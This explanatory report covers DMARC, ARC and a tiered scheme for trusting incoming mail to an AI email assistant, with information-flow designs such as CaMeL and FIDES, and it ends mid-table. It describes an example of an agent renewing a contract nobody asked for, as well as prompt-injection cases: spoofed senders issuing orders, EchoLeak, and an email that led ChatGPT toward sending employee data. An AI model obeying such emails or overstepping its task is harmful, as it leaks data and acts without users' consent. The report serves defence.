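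Because of these problems, the standard advises against publishing "p=reject" for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. An owner who still wants to should first spend at least a month on "p=none" and an equally long period on "p=quarantine", then compare the results. Herr and Levine write that few receivers do anything to accommodate indirect mail, that few organisations consider it when they set a policy, and that the document is unlikely to change that.

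### ARC

The Authenticated Received Chain, or ARC, was an attempt to keep forwarded mail from being rejected when forwarding breaks its authentication. Each participating intermediary records the authentication results for the message on arrival, then signs that record and the message. The final server can verify the chain of signatures and read the earlier results. If a mailing list recorded a DMARC pass before adding its footer, the final server could accept the message despite the later DMARC failure.

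Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, argue that the ARC experiment is finished and that operators should stop relying on ARC across the open internet. A valid chain shows who handled a message, but the final server still has to decide whether to trust those handlers. That would have required a reputation system covering a huge, changing set of forwarders, and attempts to build one failed. Receivers instead kept lists of intermediaries they accepted. ARC also doesn't record what an intermediary changed, so a message can arrive with a fully valid chain even though its text was altered. Adams and Levine warn that attackers could route mail through permissive intermediaries to get better treatment.

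An organisation could still reasonably use ARC between its own servers, where it controls every hop. For mail that passes through servers outside its control, Adams and Levine say receivers should not base delivery decisions on a valid ARC chain without strong evidence about the signers' reputation. An email assistant should apply the same caution before giving a forwarded message a higher sender tier.

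The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops these standards. It appeared in April 2026 and expires on 24 October unless a new version replaces it. CaptainDNS, a vendor, lists November 2026 as the target for settling ARC's change of status. DKIM's intended successor, provisionally called DKIM2, is still in development. It would sign the source and destination of every message and adopt some of ARC's ideas about recording how intermediaries handled it.

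### The 2026 standard and its use

According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), DMARC became a Proposed Standard on 20 May 2026, when the revision long known as DMARCbis was published. RFC 9989 covers the core protocol, and RFCs 9990 and 9991 cover reports. The revision replaces a 2015 specification that was only informational.

For a receiving organisation, the most important change concerns relaxed matching. Servers used to find the organisational domain by consulting a public list of endings such as .co.uk, because unrelated companies register names directly under these endings and keeping only the last two parts of a name would group them together. Now servers use a "tree walk", looking for DMARC records at the domain and then at its parent names, up to a fixed number of queries. A mistake in this step can let a malicious sender pass, a risk that Herr and Levine acknowledge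 under both methods. A server running older software may occasionally reach a different result from an updated one.

The revision also dropped a tag that let owners apply their policy to only a percentage of failing mail. Receivers had rarely applied the percentage accurately except at 0 and 100. A simple testing flag replaces the tag.

Herr and Levine describe SPF and DKIM as widely deployed, but a DMARC pass also requires the sender's domain to have a policy record. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to publish one, and Microsoft announced a similar requirement for its consumer mailboxes from May 2025. Google and Microsoft set the threshold at about 5,000 messages a day to their users. All three accepted "p=none", so a sender could comply without asking anyone to block forgeries.

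Passing authentication is a poor sign that mail is wanted. These rules don't cover many of the people a purchasing manager deals with. A small supplier that sends twenty emails a day is far below the threshold and may never have published a record, while a company that sends unwanted marketing has every reason to comply.

An organisation can find out how many of its own correspondents it can verify, which it couldn't learn from general adoption figures. DMARC records are public, so it can look up the policy of every domain in its supplier and customer records. It can also count the DMARC results on a month of past mail from those domains. If the result for a regular supplier is "none", the organisation can ask the supplier to publish a record before relying on authentication to recognise its mail.

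### What a pass leaves unproved

A DMARC pass means that the owner of the domain in the From address authorised its use for that message, within the limits of what SPF and DKIM can verify. Herr and Levine add that the pass carries no "explicit or implicit value assertion" about the message or the domain's owner. A receiver can still build up a reputation for the domain, because mail that passes is reliably connected with it.

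**The domain may be a lookalike.** DMARC protects a domain against people who use its exact name. Someone who registers harbor-freight.example, with the American spelling, owns a different domain and can set up all three checks correctly for it. Kucherawy's example is examp1e.com, with the digit one in place of the letter "l". Mail from it can pass even though the name is plainly meant to mislead. DMARC also doesn't check a domain's age, so the first message from a domain registered last week can pass.

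Software is better able than people to catch lookalike domains if it compares names exactly. A lookalike isn't in the furniture maker's records, even if it looks familiar to a tired reader or a language model. Domains can also contain letters from other alphabets that look the same as Latin ones. The standard requires servers to convert such names to a plain coded form before checking them, and software should also use that form when comparing names with its records.

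The display name may be false. An attacker can write "Marta Lind" in front of an address at his own domain, and the message will pass authentication for that domain. Herr and Levine describe such attacks as increasingly common and place them outside DMARC's scope. A rule that recognises correspondents should therefore never match on the display name.

**The named person may not have sent the message.** The checks validate the domain but not the part of the address before the @ sign. If the shipping firm's server lets one employee send mail as another, the message still passes, so the recipient depends on the firm's own controls to prevent this. This limit is especially important for public webmail services, where recognising the domain would mean recognising everyone with an account there.

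A separate standard, S/MIME, lets individuals sign their mail. Some sectors, including government, use it extensively, but the difficulty of distributing keys has kept it from spreading more widely.

Someone who has stolen Marta Lind's account can send email through the firm's own servers, so every check passes and the full address matches the record.

**A message can pass authentication even if the domain's owner didn't intend it.** An overly broad SPF record can let an outsider's mail pass. Someone can also replay a validly DKIM-signed message by resending it to people its author never addressed. The signature still verifies because it isn't tied to a particular delivery, a problem DKIM2 is meant to fix.

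An authenticated sender may still be lying. A fraudster can authenticate mail from his own domain as well as any bank can, and a real supplier with perfect authentication records can send an inflated invoice.

A DKIM signature covers the body of an email as it left the signing server, including any text quoted or pasted from someone else. If an employee forwards a customer's complaint with two lines of her own at the top, the signature shows that her firm's server sent the whole message, but not which parts she wrote.

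## Sorting incoming messages into sender tiers

Ordinary software assigns a message its sender tier by combining the DMARC result with the organisation's own records. It should do this before the model reads the message, partly because the model may never receive the authentication evidence. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of personal agents, notes that the mailbox interfaces these agents use return parsed fields such as the sender and subject without the raw authentication headers. An agent with only those fields can't distinguish Marta Lind's mail from a forgery.

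### The procedure

The procedure below and the tiers it assigns are a working scheme. The procedure sorts each message by its origin (inside or outside the organisation), its DMARC result, any recorded relationship with the sender, the age of the sender's domain, and whether a person or a program sent it.

```
PEOPLE      addresses on record: staff, contacts, account holders
DOMAINS     domains the organisation recognises
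SUSPENDED   addresses and domains under suspicion
Order:      COLD < AUTHENTICATED < KNOWN   (HELD is outside the order)

sender_tier(m):
    if m does not have exactly one From address: return HELD
    a = that address
    d = the domain of a, in its coded form

    if a or d is in SUSPENDED: return HELD
    if a is not in PEOPLE and d is not in DOMAINS: return COLD

    verified = m.internal or m.dmarc == "pass"
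    if not verified: return HELD
    if d has a registration date later than the record: return HELD

    if a is in PEOPLE and not m.automated: return KNOWN
    return AUTHENTICATED

part_tier(p):
    if p matches a message or file the organisation already stores:
        return the tier stored with it
    return COLD

message_tier(m):
    tiers = sender_tier(m), and part_tier(p) for each
            quoted, forwarded or attached part p of m
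    if any of tiers is HELD: return HELD
    return the lowest of tiers
```

A message counts as internal only if the organisation's own server received it from a signed-in account. The company's domain in the From line isn't enough. Staff addresses are in PEOPLE and the company's domain is in DOMAINS, so the software holds an outside message that uses a colleague's address and fails DMARC. Public webmail domains stay out of DOMAINS, so the organisation has to record customers who use them by their full addresses.

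Checking a domain's age can catch a case that authentication misses. If a supplier closes and lets its domain lapse, someone else can register the name, publish new DNS records and pass DMARC from an address that is still on file. The domain's registration date is then later than the date the address was put on file, so the software holds the message. A domain sold without lapsing usually keeps its old registration date, so this check won't catch the change of owner. A cold sender's week-old domain is worth mentioning to the reader, but it doesn't change the sender's tier, which is already the lowest.

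Automated mail usually carries headers that mark it as automated. The sender writes these headers, so the procedure uses them only to lower a message's tier. An attacker who omits them gains nothing unless he already controls a recorded address. Automated mail can't rise above the authenticated tier because no correspondent wrote it and because notifications often repeat text that somebody else typed.

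The software holds mail from a recorded sender on any DMARC result other than a pass, including "none". This could be a nuisance when a small supplier has never published a DMARC record. Herr and Levine note that many receivers run SPF and DKIM checks even when no such record exists, so the organisation could make an exception and accept a valid DKIM signature from the supplier's exact domain. If the result is a "temperror", the cause is probably a passing fault, such as an unreachable DNS server, and checking again later may resolve it. If it is a "permerror", the domain's owner usually has to fix something, such as a badly formatted record.

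Holding a message keeps it from the assistant until a person has looked at it. HELD is outside the tier order because the organisation doesn't yet know what it has received. *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling how data moves through an agent, treats data from unlabelled tools similarly. It keeps "unknown" out of the ranking from trusted to suspicious until a separate step assigns a definite label. A limit set in advance stops an unvetted classifier from changing suspicious data to trusted. The same limit makes sense for email, so a reviewer who releases a held message should give it at most the tier it would have had with a DMARC pass. The assistant should have no way to release held messages.

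### Why a verified stranger stays cold

Authentication and relationship are separate facts, and only one combination of them earns a message a tier above cold.

| | DMARC passes | DMARC doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Address or domain on record | known or authenticated | held for review |
| Neither on record | cold | cold |

The bottom row is the same in both columns because an authentication pass identifies the domain a stranger used but gives the organisation no reason to trust its owner. If a pass raised the tier, a fraudster who set up his domain carefully would be placed in a higher tier than a job applicant whose small email provider had misconfigured its authentication.

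The top row shows why a list of addresses isn't enough either. Xobni provides agents with their own inboxes, and its documentation, *Trusted Senders*, describes a true-or-false field that shows whether a message's address is on the agent's list. In the sample code, the agent executes the instructions in any message where the field is true. The documentation mentions no authentication check, so unless Xobni runs one elsewhere, anyone who types the boss's address in the From line can give the agent orders. Cloudflare's email filter can prevent this with an optional setting that applies an allow entry only if the message passes authentication.

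*Prompt Injection Defense*, the documentation for a personal agent, calls for an SPF, DKIM and DMARC check before the agent acts on an email, and applies its sender allowlist to direct messages. On its own, the email check would stop a spoofed address but let through a stranger whose email passes.

### The least trusted part

A message takes the lowest tier found among its sender and its parts:

tier(*m*) = min(tier(sender), tier(*p*₁), …, tier(*p*ₙ))

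The parts *p*₁ to *p*ₙ include quoted text, forwarded messages and attachments. Any of them may influence the model's answer, so trust in a colleague can't extend to a paragraph in the colleague's email that a stranger wrote.

This rule comes from information-flow control, a security method that attaches labels to data and tracks them as a program combines the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses two labels for this purpose, trusted and untrusted. Anything derived from both is untrusted, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) spells out. *SPA* (2026) tracks confidentiality alongside trust and combines two labelled values as

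(*c*₁, *i*₁) ⊔ (*c*₂, *i*₂) = (*c*₁ ⊔ *c*₂, *i*₁ ⊓ *i*₂)

where *c* is a value's confidentiality and *i* its integrity, or trustworthiness. The result is at least as confidential as either input and no more trustworthy than either. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply to a stranger's enquiry using the furniture maker's private price list. The draft is as confidential as the price list and as untrustworthy as the enquiry.

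The tier therefore has to stay with whatever the assistant makes from a message. It then serves as an integrity label, which records the least trusted source that influenced a piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* also describes a label that lists everyone who may have written the data. Combining two pieces of data merges their lists. This takes more bookkeeping, but if a correspondent's account turns out to have been stolen, the organisation can find every summary and note the thief may have influenced.

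To assign a tier to part of a message, the software needs evidence of where that part came from. Anyone can type the name and date above a quotation, so the software looks for the original in the organisation's own mail. When Marta Lind replies beneath the purchasing manager's question, the software finds that question among the sent messages and gives it the manager's tier. It treats a quotation it can't match as cold.

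This is strict with attachments, because a new invoice from a known supplier matches nothing already stored and so makes the whole message cold. An organisation could soften this by labelling the parts separately, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists choosing which parts to label as an unsolved problem. Separate labels help only if the software also keeps the lower-tier part out of the model's context. For example, if the manager asks whether Marta has confirmed Thursday's delivery, the software can supply Marta's two lines and leave out the PDF.

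*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes another way, called endorsement, in which someone lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. The accounts department might let a program take the invoice number and total from a supplier's PDF and compare them with the order. The endorsement would cover those two values in that comparison, but not a sentence in the same PDF about new bank details.

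The rule can lower the tier of text only if the software recognises that someone else wrote it. If a colleague pastes a stranger's paragraph into her own message without quotation marks, the paragraph gets her tier.

### Seven messages

The purchasing manager at oakline.example receives the following messages on one morning. The furniture maker has the shipping firm and its bank on record.

| Message | Verified | On record | Tier |
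|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague asks about an order | yes, signed-in account | person | known |
| Marta Lind confirms Thursday's delivery | yes | person | known |
| Marta Lind's address, with a DMARC failure | no | person | held |
| "Marta Lind" at harbor-freight.example | yes | no | cold |
| The bank reports an incoming payment | yes | domain | authenticated |
| A stranger applies for a job | yes | no | cold |
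| A colleague forwards a stranger's note | yes, signed-in account | forwarder only | cold |

Marta Lind's delivery confirmation belongs in the known tier because her address is on record, DMARC passed for her firm's domain, and the only quoted text is the manager's question. If a new colleague at her firm had sent it instead, it would belong in the authenticated tier.

The message that fails DMARC could be a forgery, or it may be a genuine message from Marta that a mailing list altered. The software holds it because rejecting all such messages would lose some genuine mail. Herr and Levine advise receivers to weigh a failure alongside other things they know, such as the usual pattern of authenticated mail from the same domain. If Marta's mail has passed every week for two years and this message arrived directly from an unfamiliar server, the reviewer has good reason to call her. If it came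 through the trade association's list, the reviewer can probably release it.

The lookalike domain harbor-freight.example needs no special treatment because it is absent from the records. Software can still compare names for similarity and treat a close match as a warning. Dartmouth's *Microsoft’s Enhanced Anti-Phishing Policy* describes a Microsoft feature that uses "fuzzy matching" to compare a sender with the addresses a user often hears from or answers. Similarity should never raise a tier, because attackers choose lookalike names for their resemblance.

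The bank's notification comes from an automated address at a recognised domain, which makes it authenticated. But many banks include a reference that the payer typed, and anyone willing to send a small sum can write one. If the bank always uses the same layout, the software can extract the date and amount and drop the reference. Otherwise it should treat the notification as cold.

The job application and its attached CV are cold, even though nothing about the application is suspicious. Cold mail still reaches a reader. The applicant may have registered a domain in her own name a month ago, and a rule that blocked new domains would reject her application.

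In the last message, the colleague wrote "Could you arrange a call with him?" above the stranger's note. She is a known sender, but the note is cold, and so is the message as a whole. If the software finds the original note in her mailbox, it can separate the note from her own line, which keeps her tier. The manager's assistant could then treat the call as a colleague's request and the note as a stranger's text. If the colleague edited the note before forwarding it, the software can't match it to the original, and a person has to decide.

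### Adding and promoting senders

Anyone who can add an address to PEOPLE can give its owner whatever the known tier permits. The safest source for these addresses is a record that the organisation already controls for other reasons, such as its supplier accounts or staff directory. An employee can propose a new contact for whoever is responsible for those records to approve. Microsoft's *Manage allows and blocks in the Tenant Allow/Block List* similarly warns that unnecessary allow entries, which are exceptions to its mail filter, expose an organisation to malicious mail. The 2024 version told administrators that in most cases they couldn't create these entries directly and had to submit the item to Microsoft and confirm that it was clean.

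The assistant should have no tool for adding trusted senders. Xobni provides one that needs only an email address. If a hostile message got the agent to call this tool once, the message's author would be trusted from then on. Xobni also determines trust when the agent retrieves a message, so adding a sender makes their old messages trusted too. A safer system would keep the tier each message had on arrival and raise it only if a person asks.

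A single reply to a stranger shouldn't move them to a higher tier, because the reply may only have been a refusal. If the assistant can send replies itself, a rule that promoted senders after one reply would let it promote strangers without anyone's involvement. Nylas, which sells email tools to developers, gives an example of how an attacker could exploit early trust. The attacker's first message offers a harmless template for status reports, and a second, a day later, asks the recipient to copy an outside address on all future reports. Neither message looks alarming alone, but a rule that promoted the sender after one exchange would give the second message a higher tier.

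Some filters promote senders without the user explicitly deciding to trust them. Mailprotector treats a new sender as trusted once the user moves a message from junk to the inbox. That may suit someone who wants to find a newsletter again, but moving the message doesn't mean she has agreed to let its publisher direct her assistant. OpenEFA's *Introducing Earned Trust*, a post from a mail-filter project, describes a slower method. A sender builds a score through properly authenticated mail, successful deliveries and an absence of spam reports, and the score carries full weight after 30 days. In the post's example, a score of 80 cuts the penalty for suspicious links from 25 points to 2.5. New senders get full scrutiny, except for a short list of services, such as payment processors, whose first message may be urgent. An attacker can also earn this kind of trust by sending a month of ordinary,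 wanted mail before a malicious message.

A sender's conduct over time is therefore useful evidence for the person who approves a new entry, but it shouldn't create the entry by itself. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) similarly classifies the parties to whom an agent might send private data as trusted, unknown or blacklisted, and an unknown party becomes trusted only through an authorisation protocol.

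Earlier outgoing mail is weaker evidence than a formal record but stronger than conduct alone. If the purchasing manager writes first to a timber merchant whose address she found herself, she has chosen the correspondent, so it is reasonable to record the address provisionally. Replies to strangers, out-of-office notices and bulk mailings shouldn't count.

### Expiry and demotion

Entries need an end date because people change jobs and domains lapse. By default, Microsoft removes an allow entry 45 days after its filter starts classifying the allowed item as clean, since the entry then has no effect. Its allow entries for spoofed senders never expire, but a tiering scheme should review such exceptions to authentication most often, because they admit mail that the organisation can't verify.

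The furniture maker's records serve a different purpose from Microsoft's, so it would make more sense for an entry to expire when a contract ends or after a year without contact than after 45 days. When Marta Lind's entry expires, her mail drops to the authenticated tier if her firm is still recognised and to the cold tier if it isn't, but she isn't blocked in either case.

A compromised account calls for a faster response. Authentication can't detect it, so the organisation usually depends on a warning from the supplier or an alert employee. It can then put the address in SUSPENDED, or the whole domain if the intruder may control the supplier's mail server. The procedure checks that list before checking authentication. Someone should also lower the stored tier of every message received from that address or domain since the suspected break-in, and of any summaries based on those messages.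 Recalculating tiers at retrieval, as Xobni does, helps because removing a sender then affects past mail at once. The suspension should last until someone has called the supplier on a number already on file and confirmed that the account is safe, rather than expire after a set time.

Senders on record should also still go through other checks. Cloudflare's *Create allow policies* describes two exceptions. "Trust sender" bypasses all detection, while "Accept sender" waives spam, spoofing and bulk-mail verdicts but keeps malicious and suspicious ones. Even "Accept sender" is wrong for a known sender, because that tier depends on the spoofing check. Clagg's *Email handling policy*, the published rules for one person's email agent, calls for careful evaluation when a request is unusual or sensitive, even if the sender is recognised.

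### Separate lists for separate workflows

A sender whom one department knows well may have no business with another. Marta Lind can tell the purchasing manager's assistant about a delivery, but an assistant that approves payments has no reason to take instructions from her. Zoho's *The security model for AI agent email* (2026) recommends a sender list for each workflow. In its examples, an agent for finance approvals processes instructions only from listed internal addresses, while a support agent accepts mail from known customer domains. Mail from unlisted senders still arrives and stays in storage, but it doesn't start a workflow.

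Ada's *Trusted senders for email* (2026), the documentation for a customer-service agent, describes a single list that covers every email address the agent handles. This broad coverage is less risky because the list only stops a model-based detector from dismissing automated messages that the business wants, such as helpdesk acknowledgements. Content moderation, protection against reply loops and a check of the headers for automatic replies all still apply, and no address can be on both the trusted and blocked lists. The list would be far too broad if it also determined who could request a refund.

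Separate lists take more upkeep, and an address removed from one may remain on another. The furniture maker could instead keep one central record that identifies each correspondent and lists the workflows in which that person counts as known. Suspending a correspondent would then take effect in every workflow, but a promotion would apply only where someone had asked for it.

### Screening tools for human readers

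HEY, a paid email service, already holds mail from first-time senders in a separate area, the Screener, until the user chooses "Yes" or "No" for each. Its ordinary spam filter runs first, according to HEY's *Screen emails like you screen calls*, so the Screener mainly handles unwanted mail that isn't spam. HEY's *The Screener* explains that users can change a decision later, and that readmitting a sender brings back their mail from the previous 90 days. Users can also approve someone in advance by adding them as a contact or giving them a code to include in the subject line.

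The Screener is a good model for letting users enrol senders explicitly, but its "Yes" means only that the user wants to hear from someone. She might say yes to a newsletter whose instructions no assistant should follow. The code in the subject line is adequate for getting a first email seen, but it would be a poor basis for a higher tier because anyone who sees it can reuse it.

Spam Resource (2020), a blog about email delivery, describes a problem with approving single addresses. After its author approved a welcome message from the shop Wish, HEY held the shop's next message because it came from a different address at the same domain. According to its current instructions, HEY lets users approve a whole domain. The authenticated tier addresses the same problem by letting the assistant recognise the firm's domain without treating every address there as a known correspondent.

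Outlook leaves the message in place and adds a notice that reads "You don't often get email from", followed by the sender. Penn State's *Microsoft adds safety tip to some incoming emails to guard against phishing* says the notice typically appears on a first message or when the sender rarely writes. Microsoft planned different wording for first messages, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Enable the First Contact Safety Tip for Exchange Online Protection* (2020) says its author had seen only this version, which doesn't distinguish a stranger from an infrequent correspondent. The University of Edinburgh's *First Contact Safety Tips* calls the notice a prompt for caution. Microsoft's *Protect yourself from phishing* says a first message is not unusual, though it can be a sign of phishing.

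How often a sender writes is a rough guide to their relationship with the recipient. An auditor who writes once a year may trigger the notice despite having a signed contract, while a marketing firm that writes every day soon stops triggering it. The notice also leaves the judgement to the reader, whereas a tier goes to the software that controls the assistant's tools.

Sophos's email service waits through a learning period, 14 days by default and up to 90, before it puts banners on mail from new senders. Without this period, every correspondent would look new on the first day. An organisation introducing tiers can avoid the same problem by running the sorting procedure on several months of stored mail and correcting its lists before the assistant relies on them.

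## What the assistant may do with mail from each tier

A sender tier has no effect until software attaches permissions to it. The table below sets out permissions for an office assistant like the purchasing manager's. Like the tiers, the table is a working proposal, and an organisation would adapt it to its own work.

| Permission | Held | Cold | Authenticated | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the model | always | unless the task concerns outside mail | no | no |
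| Metadata shown to the model | none | tier and arrival time | all | all |
| Read by a model without tools | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Summarised for the user | no | yes, separately and with the tier shown | yes | yes |
| Used as evidence | no | only of what the stranger claims | for the firm's routine notices | for the sender's own business |
| Drafted from | no | on request, without private data | yes | yes |
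| Acted on | no | only with the user's approval | filing and calendar entries | also routine replies to the sender |

A held message may be a forgery in a correspondent's name, and anything the assistant repeated from it would seem as credible as if that person had written it. Hiding the message from every model only delays its handling, because a reviewer will look at it anyway.

The assistant leaves cold mail out of its searches unless the task concerns outside mail. This default would have kept the attacker's email out of the context in EchoLeak. If the manager asks for a summary of new mail or for offers from unfamiliar suppliers, the assistant can include mail from strangers.

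A sender can put an instruction in an email's metadata, including the subject line, the display name and even the address. When a search turns up cold mail that the task doesn't call for, the model therefore gets only the tier and the arrival time, and ordinary software shows the rest directly to the user.

A model without tools can misread a stranger's message, but it can't send or delete anything as a result. This holds only if its output reaches the user as plain text, because a link or remote image can leak data. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes restricting links and images to approved addresses.

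Hostile text in one message can also spoil the summary of others. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* gives the example of an email that instructs the model to produce an empty summary. If the model summarises twenty messages at once, one such email could keep the other nineteen out of the summary. Software can prevent this by having the model summarise each cold message in a separate call. The software, rather than the model, can then add the tier to each summary.

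A stranger's email, such as the one about the supplier's supposed new bank account, is evidence only of what the stranger claims. The bank's fixed-format notice is good evidence that a payment arrived, and Marta Lind's mail is good evidence about Thursday's delivery, but both are weak evidence about anyone else's affairs.

The main danger in a draft is that it may reveal private data. A reply to a stranger who asks for a quotation might mention another customer's discount, and the manager might send it without noticing. For cold mail, the drafting model should receive only the stranger's message and whatever the manager supplies for the reply. Otherwise, an unwanted draft does little harm because, as Nylas points out, she can delete it with one click but can't recall a sent message.

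Actions need the tightest limits. When mail comes from an authenticated sender, the assistant may file a notice or enter a date in the manager's own calendar, because she can see and undo both. For a known sender, it may also send a routine reply, such as confirming a delivery slot, if the reply includes only information already in the thread. The assistant needs the manager's approval to do any of this for a stranger, because otherwise anyone with her address could fill her calendar or cause real mail to be filed away.

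### Payments and disclosures

Marta Lind is a good source on her firm's deliveries, but she has no authority over the furniture maker's money. The furniture maker should pay her invoice because it ordered and received the shipment, so her email should only start a check of its own records. A payment program can match the invoice with the order, pay the account on file for the supplier and pass any mismatch to a person. Routine payments can then run automatically without being authorised by email. This also limits the damage if a thief writes from Marta's email account.

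OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) extends the principle to everything an agent retrieves. Retrieved text may inform a consequential action but must not authorise one by itself, and the guide calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. In one of its examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. The example involves no attacker, so a spending limit and a list of approved payees can be inadequate even when all the mail is legitimate.

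Disclosure needs at least as much care as payment, because a bank can sometimes reverse a payment but a disclosure can't be undone. Marta's entry in the records identifies her but doesn't establish which documents she may see. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* proposes a separate policy for this, under which a tool may send data only if every recipient already has permission to read it. In the paper's tests, an email's permitted readers are inferred from its sender and recipients. Under that policy, the assistant could send Marta a thread she took part in, but not the price list. Hostile text might still cause the assistant to send a message, but that message could disclose much less.

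### The session takes the lowest label

Labelling each message isn't enough, because the label stays with the message while the text influences whatever the model does next. Suppose the model reads a stranger's email and then calls the send tool. The call looks the same whether the manager's request or the stranger's text led to it. Software therefore has to extend the rule for a message's parts to the whole context, and give the output the lowest label among its inputs:

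label(output) = min(label(input₁), …, label(inputₙ))

The scale needs one more level for this, because the user's request and the developer's instructions deserve more trust than any correspondent's mail:

COLD < AUTHENTICATED < KNOWN < USER

A session starts at USER. Whenever the model reads something new, the session's label *S* becomes

*S* ← min(*S*, label of the new text)

so it can fall but never rise. Before running a tool, the framework compares *S* with the level that the tool requires. If *S* is too low, the framework asks the user or refuses. Payments and disclosures of private files require USER, so even a known sender's mail can't set one off alone.

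*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* applies the same rule but reverses the scale, so higher labels mean less trust. It acknowledges that the rule may be too cautious, since much of what a model reads may not affect a given answer. It also describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the inputs that shaped an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, which can give the new answer a more trusted label.

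For example, the manager asks her assistant to look through the morning's mail about deliveries and send Marta Lind a reply confirming what the company owes. The search finds a message from Marta and one from a stranger. Marta's message is known because she typed her invoice into the body. Under the sorting procedure, a new PDF would have made it cold.

| Step | Label of the new text | Session label | Sending a reply to Marta |
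|---|---|---|---|
| The manager makes her request | user | user | runs |
| The assistant reads Marta's invoice | known | known | runs |
| The assistant reads the stranger's email | cold | cold | needs approval |
| The assistant writes the reply | cold | cold | needs approval |
| The manager approves the reply | none | cold | runs once |

Even if the stranger is only offering cheaper freight, the software asks the manager to approve the reply, because it can't detect whether the stranger's email changed the amount in the reply or added a second recipient. The approval covers only that message. The session stays cold, so the next reply needs approval too. If the assistant saves a note of what the company owes, the note is also cold, and any later session that reads it becomes cold.

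If the assistant had replied to Marta before opening the stranger's email, the reply would have needed no approval, so an assistant that knows the labels could do its trusted work first. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a failure of this kind, in which an agent looked up a list of Slack channels it didn't need, which lowered its label before the real work began.

### Restricting combinations of powers

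Tracking labels takes special software. An organisation without it can still avoid giving one assistant every power that an attack needs.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three features that are dangerous together in an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can reach an agent with all three can trick it into sending out the data. A mailbox contains both private data and strangers' text, so an ordinary email assistant needs only a send tool, or a reply window that loads images, to have all three. Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination altogether, because the vendors of the separate tools can't protect them from it.

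Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. An agent may have at most two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs supervision from a person or through some other reliable check. Property [C] is broader than Willison's "external communication" criterion, so the rule also covers an attack that deletes mail without leaking any.

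Meta applies the rule to three versions of an imaginary Email-Bot. The first has no access to private data, which might suit a public enquiries desk but not a personal inbox. The second can read everything but can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which is close to the table of permissions above. The third can access private data and send mail, but reads only mail from trustworthy senders, "such as close friends". Here Meta treats a sender tier as if it removed all untrustworthy input, although stolen accounts and forwarded text can still bring it in. Meta also warns that its rule doesn't address misinformation in the agent's answers.

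OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides an attack into a source, through which the attacker influences the agent, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Its example is an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email was written as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, and it stated that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In tests where the user asked for deep research on the day's emails and for every source about a new employee process, the attack worked 50% of the time.

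OpenAI compares such attacks to social engineering, where an employer expects some deceptions to succeed and limits the harm they can do, for example by capping the refunds a customer service worker can grant. OpenAI's control on outgoing data, Safe Url, checks whether ChatGPT would send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. This kind of control can work even when the sender is unknown, so it is a useful backup when an email has been assigned to the wrong tier.

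### Designs that separate reading from acting

Willison's 2023 proposal splits the assistant between two language models: a privileged model that takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model that reads outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the manager asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. It then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model has the controller display `$VAR2`, completing the request without seeing the email or the summary.

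The privileged model may receive an answer from the quarantined model only if software can verify it, for example when the answer must be one of a few fixed categories. Willison calls his own solution "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that leaks text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also doesn't stop hostile text from changing the quarantined model's answer. If the manager asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in Marta's last email, hostile text quoted in that email could make the quarantined model return a different address, and the privileged model would send the contract there without receiving any suspicious text.

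CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this gap. Its privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before any outside text arrives. A custom interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). For the contract, a policy could require that the recipient's address come from the supplier's record. Outside text can still determine which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a step.

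FIDES, the design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, hides less text from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns text that would lower the session's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees all other text directly. It can open a variable if it has to, but this lowers the session's label, and the policy may then block later actions. FIDES also checks each part of a tool call separately, so a policy can require that the decision to send and the recipient both come from trusted text while allowing the message body to contain a summary of outside mail.

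*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tests a simpler arrangement. A reader agent sees the raw email but has no send tool. It writes a summary in JSON, a structured text format, with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and action items. An actor agent with the send tool receives only this summary. The actor still reads text derived from the email, which Willison had warned against.

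### What the tests found

Most of these results come from *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated tasks in an office suite, Slack, travel booking and banking. It launched in 2024 with 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attack goals, such as sending a security code to the attacker. Later papers count 35 or 36 goals. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt *AgentDojo* so that a coordinating agent hands out work to specialised agents for email, calendars and so on, then retested CaMeL on the new version.

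| Design | Test set | Successful attacks | Task completion lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-model pattern | none in Willison's proposal | not measured | not measured |
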